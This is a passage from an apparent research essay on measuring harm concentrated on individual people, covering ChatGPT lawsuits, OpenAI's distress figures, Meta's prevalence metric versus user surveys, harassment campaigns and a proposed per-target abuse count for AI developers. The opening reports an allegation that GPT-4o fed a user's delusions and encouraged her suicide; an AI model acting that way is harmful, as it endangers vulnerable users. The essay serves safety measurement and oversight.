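A recent lawsuit illustrates what such a study could miss. Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old woman from Alabama, died in June 2025, and her family sued OpenAI a year later. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman Who Walked Into Traffic* that, according to her family, Madison began using ChatGPT in December 2024 for help with emails and expenses. The family alleges that over the following months GPT-4o fed her grandiose religious delusions and encouraged her suicide.

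OpenAI did not reply to Harrison Dupré's request for comment, so the public account comes from one side. If it is accurate, a sample of Madison's early conversations would have contained nothing alarming. Her trust in the chatbot and her beliefs about herself would have carried over from one conversation to the next, even when each transcript started from scratch. A grader that read only one of the later conversations might have seen a devout woman discussing her faith, but with the whole history it could have seen how much she had changed in six months.

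Even isolated failures add up over six months. Someone who received 35 responses a week would receive 910 in that time. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 60% chance of at least one harmful response, although a typical conversation would carry very little risk.

Harrison Dupré counted more than two dozen lawsuits alleging that long use of ChatGPT caused psychological harm, death or other damage. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The number of lawsuits can't show how common such harm is. A death after long use also doesn't prove that a chatbot contributed to it, because with hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot tells them. The best evidence of whether it contributed would be the full record, in order, of what it told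 the person who died.

### Users and messages

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. It counted both users and messages:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |

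These figures count signs of distress in users, not harmful responses, and ChatGPT may have responded well to most of the messages. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in September 2025, according to Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people and 0.15% about 1.2 million.

The two shares can be combined to estimate how many flagged messages each flagged user sends. Suppose U people send M messages in a week, and the detector flags a share u of the users and a share m of the messages. There are then m × M flagged messages and u × U flagged users, so:

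flagged messages per flagged user = (M / U) × (m / u)

M / U is the number of messages an average user sends. For psychosis or mania, m / u is 0.01 / 0.07, or one seventh, and for emotional attachment it is one fifth. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of messages per user. If it were 35 a week, a flagged user would send an average of five messages a week with signs of psychosis or mania, or seven with signs of attachment. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded. A published 0.01% could be from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the five messages could be from two to eight.

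The formula doesn't work for the suicide figures because the share of messages includes implicit signs and the share of users doesn't. Some of the flagged messages must come from people outside the 0.15%, so the result would be too high.

False alarms inflate the count of users more than the count of messages. Suppose the detector wrongly flagged 1 message in 100,000 for psychosis or mania, and everyone sent 35 messages a week. Only a tenth of the flagged messages would be false alarms, but they would be spread across different people, about 0.035% of users, or half of the published 0.07%. The other half would show genuine signs, in about nine messages each.

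OpenAI warns that its detector produces false positives, which it accepts because a stricter detector would miss too many real cases. A developer could reduce false positives by counting a user only after two or more flagged messages, though that would miss anyone who mentioned a crisis only once.

A weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people appear every week. If they do, 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania over a year, but if different people appear each week, the yearly share could be as high as 3.6%. A small group in continuous distress may need individual help, while brief episodes in many people may call for better default behaviour.

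To estimate harm, a developer would have to combine these counts with the quality of the responses. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses in production by 65% for psychosis, mania and similar conditions, by 65% for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. But it doesn't give the rates before or after the update, so readers can't work out how many distressed users received a bad response. The post gives scores on deliberately difficult test conversations, such as 91% for suicide and self-harm, but those don't represent production traffic.

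People also disagree about which responses are bad. Clinicians who judged responses in these areas for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so two careful graders could reach different totals for the same user.

### Harmful responses per user

If a developer can label responses well enough, it can count the harmful ones each account receives. It can then apply the measures of concentration and severity from earlier sections to users instead of responses. The table shows the results for versions A and C of the example deployment, assuming that everyone harmed is a user and the harmful responses are equally severe.

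| Measure | Version A | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users harmed | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Most harmful responses to one user | 1 | 400 |
| CVaR over the worst 1,000 users | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR over the worst 10 users | 1 | 40.9 |

The share of users harmed makes version C look better, just as the share of conversations did. CVaR over the worst 1,000 users, or 0.1% of the total, is the same for both versions because those users receive all 1,000 harmful responses in each. It differs only when calculated over a much smaller group. With a million users, a conventional choice such as the worst 5% would include 50,000 people, nearly all of them unharmed, and both versions would score 0.02.

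The maximum identifies the user in version C, but one grading error repeated through a long conversation could put a novelist with a violent plot at the top. A developer could have a person check the ten or twenty highest-ranked accounts, which is much less work than checking a random sample large enough to include the same users.

The period over which a metric counts harmful responses matters as much as how it counts them. Somebody who receives two harmful responses a day would never stand out in a daily count but would have received about 360 after six months. However, keeping months of conversations creates privacy risks, and Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time. A developer could instead delete the text and keep a running count for each account. This would protect users' privacy better, but nobody could then check whether the responses had been labeled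 correctly.

Accounts also don't match people exactly, since one person may use several accounts and a family may share one. Counting by account can miss third parties, like the woman in version B.

### The same response to different users

Counting harmful responses per user still treats a response as equally harmful to everyone who receives it. *Safe for Whom?* tested this assumption with health and money advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in both fields wrote profiles of fictional users with low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A grader then scored each piece of advice from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without information about the user and once for each profile.

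| What the grader knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Low vulnerability | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4 | About 5 |
| High vulnerability | 3 | 3 |

The advice was the same in every row. For health, the score without a profile matched the score for the least vulnerable users, although the average across the three groups was about 4. A grader with no information about the user seems to score advice as if that person had few problems.

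The study tested whether users could protect themselves by describing their circumstances. It added one, three or five facts to the request, such as the user's income or debts. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but it was still about a point below the score from a grader that had no information about them.

Choosing the facts more carefully made no significant difference. The researchers tried both the facts that professionals considered most important for safety and those that users said they would be most likely to mention. On average, the two lists shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. However, people may reveal less in practice than they say they would.

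Nobody checked the grader's scores against human experts' scores. The grader may lower a score whenever a profile mentions hardship, whether or not the advice is dangerous for that person. The direction of the result is plausible and was the same for all three models, but the two-point drop is only a rough estimate of the difference in risk.

If the result holds, a developer that wanted an accurate per-user total would have to weight each response by the user's circumstances. Some of that information may already be in the user's earlier conversations or in details saved by a memory feature. The study covered only single requests, so it doesn't show whether models give safer advice as they learn more about someone.

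## How content moderation research measures harassment of one target

Social media companies had to measure abuse of third parties long before chatbots became popular, because the victim of an abusive post is rarely the person who wrote it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes an average much like a harm rate. It has also privately surveyed users about what happened to them, and their answers suggested a far worse picture than the published average. Neither measure counts how much abuse any one person receives, so academics and journalists who study harassment campaigns have had to count it themselves.

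### Prevalence

Meta's main measure is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that are views of rule-breaking content:

prevalence = views of rule-breaking content / all views of content

Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that are of violating content, by labelling samples of content for violations (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024*, 2024). Two Meta executives, Davis and Bhattacharyya, published the company's first prevalence figures for bullying in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*. In the third quarter of 2021, prevalence was 0.05% to 0.06% on Instagram and 0.14% to 0.15% on Facebook.

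The measure counts views, so popular content weighs more. A mocking video with a million views counts a million times, while a cruel comment that only its target reads counts once. This is reasonable for measuring how much bad content the public sees, but it gives very little weight to abuse of one person.

If the 400 harmful responses about the woman in version B had been comments on a social network with a billion views a day, and only she had read them, they would have added 0.00004 percentage points to that day's prevalence. If she had viewed 2,000 items that day, a fifth of them would have been abuse directed at her.

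The bullying figure also leaves out bullying that a reviewer can't recognise from the content alone. Davis and Bhattacharyya say it covers only cases where Meta can decide that a rule was broken without further information, "such as a report from the person experiencing it". Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still describes the metric in much the same way.

"Hi slut" may be a joke when a close friend posts it on a woman's profile and bullying when several people do. Meta bans the word "slut" whatever the intent, so its metric would count both the joke and the bullying. But if a former friend wrote "everyone knows what you did" under a girl's photograph every day, a reviewer who saw only one of the comments would have no reason to label it bullying, and the metric could miss the abuse because it contains no banned words.

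By early 2025, the prevalence of harassment on Facebook had fallen to about half its 2021 level. Briefly's *Meta says online harassment is up and false flags are down* quotes Meta as saying that it rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% because users shared more rule-breaking content in March. It rose again in the third quarter, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributes that increase largely to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work.

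Meta's written summaries of its two 2026 reports give no figure for bullying. The later report, *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), covers the first half of the year and says prevalence "remained consistent across most problem areas", with two named exceptions that don't include bullying.

Comparisons over several years are risky because a change in labelling can look like a change in behaviour. In late 2025, the reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says it only "appeared to increase" because of reviewer training and workflow. It also says that AI tools will help measure prevalence from the next report on, which could shift the figures again.

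### What Meta asked its users

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. On 5 October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about what he called a gap in how the company understood harm. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, reproduces the email.

According to Béjar, 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days. Of those, 1% reported it, and 2% of the reports led Instagram to remove the content. Out of 10,000 users, about 5,100 would have had a bad experience, 51 would have reported it, and one would have seen the content removed. The email's final figure of 0.02% is the share of people with a bad experience who saw the content removed, which is about 0.01% of all users.

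Meta had two surveys of this kind. The older Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS) asked people whether they had seen or experienced a problem such as bullying, and asked those who said yes how intense it was. Béjar's team at Instagram helped create a more detailed survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). BEEF had a separate question for people who had witnessed bullying, according to a court exhibit reproduced by the Molly Rose Foundation.

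Béjar's email also gave figures for users aged 13 to 15, but these were too high. The survey asked everyone whether they had had any bad experience in the past week, and only those who said yes went on to give their age and the details. The email therefore presented percentages of the teenagers who had had some bad experience as percentages of all teenagers that age.

Meta's researchers later corrected the figure for unwanted sexual advances from 24.4% to 13%, as Béjar told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023). The correction implies that about 53% of the age group had had some bad experience, since 13 / 24.4 is 0.53. Multiplying the other two figures by 0.53 gives a rough idea of what they should have been:

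| Ages 13 to 15, previous seven days | Unadjusted figure in the email | Share of the whole age group |
|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted advances | 24.4% | 13% (Meta's correction) |
| Were the target of bullying | 21.8% | About 12% (estimate) |
| Compared themselves negatively with others | 39.4% | About 21% (estimate) |

Béjar sent the adjusted figures for all three to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, before a later meeting. Even after the adjustment, about one in eight young teenagers reported receiving an unwanted sexual advance in a single week.

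### Why the two measures disagree

The 51% survey figure and the 0.05% prevalence figure can both be true, because the first is a share of people, the second is a share of views, and people view a lot of content.

The chance of seeing bullying at least once grows with the number of items viewed, just as the chance of a harmful response grows with the length of a conversation. If each item has a 0.055% chance of being bullying, in line with Instagram's 2021 figure, the same formula gives:

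| Items viewed in a week | Chance of seeing bullying at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 500 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 42% |
| 2,000 | 67% |

So most heavy users could see bullying every week even if its prevalence sounds negligible. The real shares of users who see it would be lower if bullying clusters in the same people's feeds, as failures can cluster in the same conversations.

The best-known comparison of the two measures is in a complaint on behalf of 33 US states. According to Social Media Today, the complaint contrasts Meta's statement that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views contained hate speech with TRIPS results, in which 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. The two figures are compatible, because someone who viewed only about 200 items at Meta's reported rate would have a 19% chance of seeing hate speech. The states' better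 point is that people who hear only Meta's figure will think they are unlikely to come across hate speech.

The second cause of the gap is that the survey counts many things that Meta's rules allow. Béjar's email describes a comment on his 16-year-old daughter's post about cars that told her to get back to the kitchen. It upset her deeply, but he thought it was far from breaking a rule. The survey also counts negative comparison, which can happen without any abuse, such as when someone sees other people's holiday photographs.

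Such cases seem to be common. Béjar told the Senate that before 2015, well over 90% of the problems users reported to Facebook did not break its rules. In half of the cases that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked benign to outsiders. A Facebook study using 2018 data found that users considered borderline content as harmful as content that broke the rules.

Narrow rules can make prevalence look better without changing what users see. According to Media Matters' *Former Meta security expert details how executives ignored warnings*, Meta's rules did not clearly prohibit adults from flooding the comments on a teenager's posts with kiss emojis. A reviewer would allow each emoji, so prevalence would not change.

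Surveys also have errors. People misremember dates and may report something from last month as if it had happened this week. TRIPS let them answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" and excluded those answers, so that people would be less likely to report older experiences as recent. People with a grievance may also be more willing to fill in a survey, but a survey inside Instagram can't reach anyone who has left because of abuse.

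Béjar notes that the older TRIPS figures were within range of the BEEF findings, which makes it less likely that the wording of one questionnaire produced the result. But both surveys relied on what users remembered and chose to report, so they could share a bias.

The mistake with the age groups, the largest survey error on record here, nearly doubled the figure for unwanted advances. But 51% is more than 900 times 0.055%, so the different unit and the wider definition must account for nearly all of the gap. Nobody knows how much each contributes. Béjar wrote in his email that Meta did not know what share of the content that people experienced as harassment broke its rules, and he asked the company to find out.

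The surveys have the same weakness as prevalence when measuring concentrated harm. They ask whether something happened, so a girl who received one insult and a girl who received 400 both answer yes. The question about intensity helps a little, since the second girl would probably say it was worse, but nobody could tell from her answer how many messages she received.

### Meta's reply and the trials

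Meta often responds to evidence of targeted abuse by citing prevalence. In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported on comments aimed at members of the US Congress before and after Meta relaxed its moderation in January 2025. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that comments containing bullying or personal harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900, and targeted hate from 6,900 to more than 30,000. A Meta spokesman responded that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

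Both sides could be right. If each of the 24,200 additional bullying comments had 1,000 views, and Facebook had 100 billion views a day, those comments would add about 0.0008 percentage points to prevalence over a month. Meta publishes its figures in steps of 0.01 percentage points, so an increase that small would usually not show up.

A policy change also weakens the reply. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Zuckerberg had rolled back the company's hate speech policies earlier in 2025. When a rule stops covering a kind of insult, views of that insult no longer count toward prevalence. The Center's totals are limited too, because they treat lawmakers as a group. An increase of 24,200 comments could mean a few dozen more for each member of Congress, or it could be concentrated on a handful of them.

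Several US states have argued in court that prevalence misleads the public. Tennessee alleges in its complaint that Meta uses its enforcement reports "to create the façade that Instagram is a safe platform". New Mexico also objected to the metric in its complaint, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Jury ordered Meta Platforms to pay USD 375 million in civil penalties*. In March 2026, the jury in the New Mexico case set the penalty at $5,000 per violation, so the $375 million total implies 75,000 violations.

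That jury considered whether particular safety statements by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Davis had misled users, along with a checklist of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, Lee reports in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children in 1st wave*. It did not have to decide whether prevalence is a good measure. Meta's lawyers said the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful content, and acknowledged that some gets through, according to Newsday. A judge heard New Mexico's separate public nuisance claim in May (New Mexico Courts, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026).

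The multistate case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Béjar testified on the first day, having already appeared in trials in Los Angeles, New Mexico and Tennessee (Mekelburg and Poritz, 2026, *Ex-Meta Staffer Testifies Daughter, 14, Was Prey on Instagram*). Meta denied wrongdoing. Eight days later, before the jury reached a verdict, the two sides announced a settlement worth up to $17 billion over ten years.

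Under the settlement, which needed a court's approval, Meta would have to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, accept an independent auditor and make no misleading statements about its safety features. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists no duty to publish survey results alongside prevalence. Béjar had asked the Senate for something similar, a public quarterly figure for the share of teenagers who had received unwanted sexual advances.

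Faster answers will not help many people if only 1% of those with a bad experience report it. The settlement also requires a better reporting tool, and Béjar's earlier work suggests that this can make a big difference. When Facebook first offered 13- and 14-year-olds a series of questions about bullying, 11% completed it. After his team rewrote the questions in language it had tested with teenagers, 82% did. The number of reports therefore depends heavily on how easy it is to report.

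### Dogpiling and the shape of a campaign

In dogpiling, many people send messages to one person, and the total overwhelms that person even if each message is mild and breaks no rule. If five hundred strangers each tell a woman that her article was embarrassing, each has expressed an opinion, and most moderators would rightly leave any one of those messages up.

Meta has a policy against what it calls mass harassment or brigading. Davis and Bhattacharyya give the example of a state-sponsored group that uses private groups to organise mass posting on dissidents' profiles. They add that Meta needs more information or context to enforce the policy. Meta's prevalence metric for bullying excludes cases that need context, so it probably misses most of the behaviour this policy covers.

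To measure a harassment campaign, a researcher first has to decide who counts as a target. The easiest method is to count messages that tag a person's account, but this misses people whom others discuss without tagging, and it includes messages of support. Searching for a name finds more messages, but also finds ones about other people with the same name.

The number of messages alone does not say much about what happened to the target. In the three invented cases below, one person receives 400 messages each time:

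| | Stalker | Dogpile | Bot raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that sent messages | 1 | 380 | 400, run by one person |
| Duration | 40 days | 2 days | 5 minutes |
| Most messages in one hour | 5 | 90 | 400 |

Blocking one account would stop the stalker but do almost nothing about the dogpile. Limiting comments to people who have followed the target for at least a month would stop most of the bots and many of the strangers, but not a former partner. If each message had one reader, all three cases would contribute equally to prevalence.

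A burst is a period with far more messages than usual, so detecting one requires an estimate of the usual rate. Suppose a streamer's chat normally gets two messages a minute from new accounts. If these arrived independently, following a Poisson distribution, ten or more would arrive in the same minute about once every 15 days of continuous chat. An alarm set at ten would therefore give one streamer few false alarms, but across 10,000 such channels running all day, it would go off by chance about 670 times a day.

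Real messages do not arrive independently. A good joke can also prompt many people to reply at once, so the true number of false alarms would be higher. Researchers usually need a second sign of harassment, such as hateful words, near-identical text or accounts created on the same day.

### Campaigns that researchers have measured

Gamergate was a harassment campaign that began in August 2014, after a former boyfriend of the game developer Zoë Quinn published accusations about Quinn. Its supporters said they were fighting for ethics in games journalism. Newsweek tested that claim in *Is GamerGate About Media Ethics or Harassing Women?* (2014). For the article, the analytics company BrandWatch counted how many tweets with the campaign's hashtag each recipient got from 1 September to late October.

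| Target | Role | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Brianna Wu | Game developer | 38,952 |
| Anita Sarkeesian | Critic of sexism in games | 35,188 |
| Zoë Quinn | Game developer | 10,400 |
| Nathan Grayson | Journalist at the centre of the accusations | 732 |

People used the #GamerGate hashtag more than two million times, but that total doesn't show how many tweets each person received. Zoë Quinn received 14 times as many tweets as the journalist whose ethics were supposedly in question.

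The counts don't show how many of the tweets were abusive. BrandWatch's software classed most of them as neutral in tone. Much of the traffic might have been ordinary argument, but software that scores one tweet at a time would also class most tweets in a dogpile as neutral.

Averaging over the whole period also hides the timing. Wu's total works out to about 700 tweets a day, but Wu became a major target only in the second week of October. If nearly all of the tweets came after that, the average was about 2,400 a day.

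Academic work on Gamergate has concentrated on the senders. In *Measuring #GamerGate*, Chatzakou, Kourtellis and colleagues (2017) collected 1.6 million tweets from 340,000 users and compared them with random users. The Gamergate users had more friends and followers, and their tweets were more negative and hateful. These differences help identify accounts that take part in such campaigns, but they can't show how much abuse reached any one person.

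In the summer of 2021, attackers flooded the chats of streamers on Twitch with hateful messages, often using bots. In *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), Catherine Han, Joseph Seering and colleagues measured these attacks across the platform and interviewed streamers and the developers of moderation bots. Streamers who described themselves as Black or LGBTQ+ were disproportionately targeted, and most messages were anti-Black or antisemitic. Some raids looked like deliberate attacks on a particular streamer's identity, while others were closer to trolling that could have hit anyone.

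In a lawsuit it filed in September 2021, Twitch linked about 3,000 bot accounts to one user. An attack from these accounts would look to a streamer like the work of a mob, and a researcher who counted distinct senders would greatly overestimate the number of attackers.

It is harder to follow a campaign from one platform to another, because the people organising it may use different names on each. In *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, a study of 8 million posts on 4chan's politics board, Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2017) looked at YouTube videos that users of the board had linked to. They compared the times of the YouTube comments with the times of the posts in the 4chan thread. The more closely the two matched, the more hate words the YouTube comments tended to contain. This method can connect activity on the two platforms without identifying anyone, but it can't prove that any particular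 commenter came from 4chan.

Studies of harassed researchers have mostly surveyed the targets. In 2021, Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19 and found that 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence and 15% had received death threats. The scientists chose whether to respond, and those who had been harassed may have been more likely to do so, so the true shares among scientists who gave interviews could well be lower. Like Meta's surveys, this one counted a person who received one death threat the same as a person who received a hundred.

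Interview studies cover fewer people in more detail. For a study of internet harassment and its impact on researchers, Doerfler, Forte and colleagues (2021) interviewed academics, journalists and activists about who had attacked them and how the attacks unfolded and affected their work. A target can describe emails, phone calls and complaints to an employer as parts of one campaign, even though no platform's records would connect them. But interviews can't show how common such campaigns are.

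### What these studies miss

Anyone who collects messages after a campaign will miss those that the senders or the platform have already deleted. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (Matias, Johnson et al., 2015) analysed reports that the nonprofit Women, Action & the Media collected over three weeks in November 2014. It describes how some harassers rely on deletion in "tweet and delete" harassment, where the sender posts a threat, waits for the target to see it and removes it. Twitter at that time required a link to the tweet and did not accept screenshots, so victims could not use a screenshot as evidence of a deleted threat.

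Deletion also biases the data. A platform removes the worst messages first, so a researcher who collects data a month later sees a milder campaign than the target experienced. Researchers can avoid this by collecting messages as people post them, but they have to know in advance whom to watch.

Almost no one except the platform and the participants can read private messages. Public posts may be a small part of a harassment campaign that also uses direct messages, email and phone calls. Targets can donate their own records to researchers, but few want to sort through several hundred threats to do so.

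Messages to a victim usually stop when she leaves a platform, so in a count of messages per target, a woman who closed her account because she could not stand any more harassment looks the same as one whose harassers lost interest. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to record whether each account still exists and, ideally, ask the owners of closed accounts why they left.

The last obstacle is ethical. A dataset that ranks people by how much abuse they receive is also a list of victims, and harassers could use it to find people already worn down by abuse. Publishing the text of a threat can draw new attention to it, because anyone can search for the words. Most targets have not agreed to take part, and asking them may make them relive the harassment.

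Ethics rules can prevent researchers from measuring harm to one person. Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members pick out individuals, collect personal information about them and encourage harassment. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson studied what happened in 2022 when several technology companies tried to force it offline. After a few weeks of interruptions, the forum came back with roughly half its former activity and traffic. The researchers were not permitted to analyse individuals, so they could count posts and active users but not follow what happened to the people the forum had singled out. Half as many posts could mean half as much abuse for each of them, or it could mean that the casual members had left and the most committed ones were still harassing the same few people.

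## Metrics that count by target, whether a person or a group

An AI developer is better placed than an outside researcher to count abuse per target, because it has the responses its model gave, including those nobody posted. No developer appears to have published such a count. Some companies already do parts of one for other purposes, but the procedure below is mostly a proposal.

### The count, step by step

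The developer first has to work out whom each response is about. A language model can pick out names, but the target's name may appear only in the request. If the pupil writes "make it crueller" in his tenth message, the response may just say "she", so the program has to check earlier messages.

Counting by target also requires checking whether each name belongs to a real person. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Without this check, a per-target count could rank a fictional character as the most threatened person.

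YouTube does this step for faces when people ask. A channel owner gives YouTube a photo ID and a short selfie video, as Rijo explains in *Likeness detection* (2026). YouTube turns the video into a mathematical template of the face and compares each new upload with the template once, but it does not scan older videos. It shows the person any matches so that they can request removal.

OpenAI has described something closer to a per-target record for its video generator, Sora. According to its *Creating with Sora safely*, people who registered their likeness could always see the videos that included it, even other users' drafts.

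Next, the developer has to combine all references to the same person. The teacher might appear under her full name, "Ms" and a surname, a misspelling or a nickname. If 400 harmful responses were divided equally among five versions of a name, the highest count would be 80. The developer could also mistakenly combine two people who share a name. A reviewer can notice that and separate them, but may never see the case of a victim whose count is split.

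Counting by target is easier when the person has supplied a reference. In September 2026, YouTube added voice to its face matching to make the matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). No developer is known to do the equivalent for names in text.

The closest known practice for text is Anthropic's Clio, which summarises conversations and groups the summaries by meaning, across accounts. In one case it grouped conversations from many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so covering the example deployment's 2 million conversations a day would cost about $1,000 daily.

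However, Clio groups conversations by what users ask for, so it may not separate one target from another. The 200 accounts in version B could end up in a group called "write insults" with people insulting thousands of others. The model that writes the summaries is also instructed to leave out private information. Anthropic skips some of Clio's privacy steps when it runs the system for safety, but the paper doesn't list this as one of them. The woman's name may therefore be removed before the grouping starts.

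The other steps are proposals. The developer has to choose a period to count over. As with counts per user, a daily count would miss slow abuse, such as the reports that Jane Doe's ex-boyfriend allegedly produced over several months. Counting over a day, a month and six months would cover both sudden and slow attacks.

Each harmful response gets a weight for severity, and a person's score is the sum of the weights. If an insult counts for 1 and a credible death threat for 50, someone who receives ten threats scores 500 and someone who receives 400 insults scores 400. If a threat counts for 30 instead, the person who receives ten threats scores only 300, and the order reverses. Nobody has a good way to choose between 30 and 50, so a report should include the unweighted count alongside the score.

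The number of distinct accounts helps the developer decide what to do. If one account requested all 400 responses, closing it would help. If the requests came from 200 accounts, the developer would do better to find out what prompted them and change how the model handles requests about that person. As with the Twitch raids, though, 200 accounts could belong to one person.

Finally, the developer reports the highest counts beside the average, without naming the targets. For version B, it would report a harm rate of 0.01%, a highest count of 400 from 200 accounts, and a next-highest count of 1.

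### Why a weak grader can be enough

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 10,000 or so false alarms in the example deployment far outnumber the real harms, but grouping the flags by target makes them much more useful. If false alarms fall at random, the number to expect for one person is:

expected false alarms = false positive rate × harmless responses that name the person

If the chatbot names someone in 2,000 harmless responses, the expected number of flags is about two. Chance can't explain 400 flagged responses about that person.

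This works even if the grader misses most of the harm. If it catches only 5% of harmful responses, it raises about 50 correct flags in version B among 10,000 false ones, so a flagged response picked at random has a 1 in 200 chance of being harmful. But about 20 of the correct flags concern the woman, and the 100 harmless responses that name her should produce only 0.1 false alarms.

The developer also needs a threshold for when a person looks at the responses. Suppose the chatbot names 100,000 people in a day, each in 100 harmless responses. The Poisson distribution gives the number of people who would reach each threshold by chance:

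| Flags needed for a review | People who reach it by chance in a day |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 470 |
| 3 | About 15 |
| 5 | 0.008, or one person every 130 days |

A threshold of five would hardly ever waste a reviewer's time, and the woman would pass it easily.

Slower abuse has to be counted over a longer period. Someone named in 2,000 harmless responses a day gets about two false alarms a day, so one additional correct flag each day would go unnoticed. Over 30 days, though, the correct flags would raise the total from about 60 to about 90, and chance rarely moves a count of 60 by more than about 15.

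### False alarms gather on certain people

False alarms don't fall at random, although all of the above assumes they do. A murder victim whose case is in the news might appear in 50,000 harmless responses in a day. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of them because they describe violence, she gets 1,000 flags even though nobody has used the chatbot to harm her. That is far more than the woman in version B gets, and twenty times the number expected from the average false positive rate.

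A name alone can also raise a score. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) report that a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 out of 1 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. They also took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. In the Reddit comments, some names raised the average score by more than 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02.

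These averages are small, but they can matter near the cut-off. Depending on the cut-off, changing the name could change the label of 10% to 40% of the comments the model had labelled toxic. Prabhakaran and colleagues explain that a model can learn to treat a name as negative if the name often appears in negative contexts in its training text. The models are from 2019, and today's graders may well be less sensitive to names.

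Graders still confuse abuse with text that resembles it. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) found that a small safety model released in 2025 flagged about 65% of test messages that quoted or referred to hate speech to oppose it. If graders make the same mistake with abuse of individuals, a woman who pastes in threats she has received and asks for help writing to the police would raise the count of abuse against her. Anthropic's classifiers made a related error with CVs, possibly because CVs contain so many personal details. A job seeker who revised a CV thirty times could be counted as the target of a stalker.

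There are partial remedies. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest scoring a text several times with different names and averaging the results, which removes the effect of the name. This wouldn't help the murder victim, because the words around her name would still describe violence. Comparing her count with last month's would help if the case had been in the news for a while, but it would also make steady abuse look normal. The share of responses flagged separates these two women well, at 2% and about 80%, but like any conditional rate, it would miss heavy abuse of a celebrity.

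So a person has to read a sample of the responses about whoever is at the top of the list. This would take a lot of time if there were many false alarms, but the same few famous victims and defendants would probably come up every week, and a reviewer could learn to recognise them.

### Victims' reports

The developer can also ask people to report what has happened to them. For *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms*, Hakami, Shafin and colleagues surveyed 230 students at a US university and interviewed 15 of them. Of the 116 who had experienced online abuse, 65 had reported it to a platform. The other 51 gave these reasons for not doing so:

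| Reason for not reporting | Students |
|---|---|
| The abuse was not severe enough | 20 |
| They were used to it | 15 |
| They did not know they could | 9 |
| They could not report anonymously | 7 |

The 15 who were used to abuse make concentrated harm especially hard to measure, because the people who receive the most abuse may be the most likely to stop reporting it. Women were also more likely than men to report abuse (74% against 48%), so a count based only on reports would understate abuse of men relative to abuse of women.

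Reports can link incidents to each other. One student received the same threats seven times from different accounts. Another heard from the same man by phone and on WhatsApp, Snapchat and Instagram.

Someone harmed by a chatbot's text often has only the words a harasser sent her, with no post or account to report. A developer could let her paste those words into a form and search its records for the response. A match would show which account had requested the text, and the developer could then look for more about her. She could also supply her own nicknames and misspellings, which would solve much of the problem of linking the different names used for her. The search would fail if the harasser had rewritten the text, used another company's model, or waited until the developer had deleted its records.

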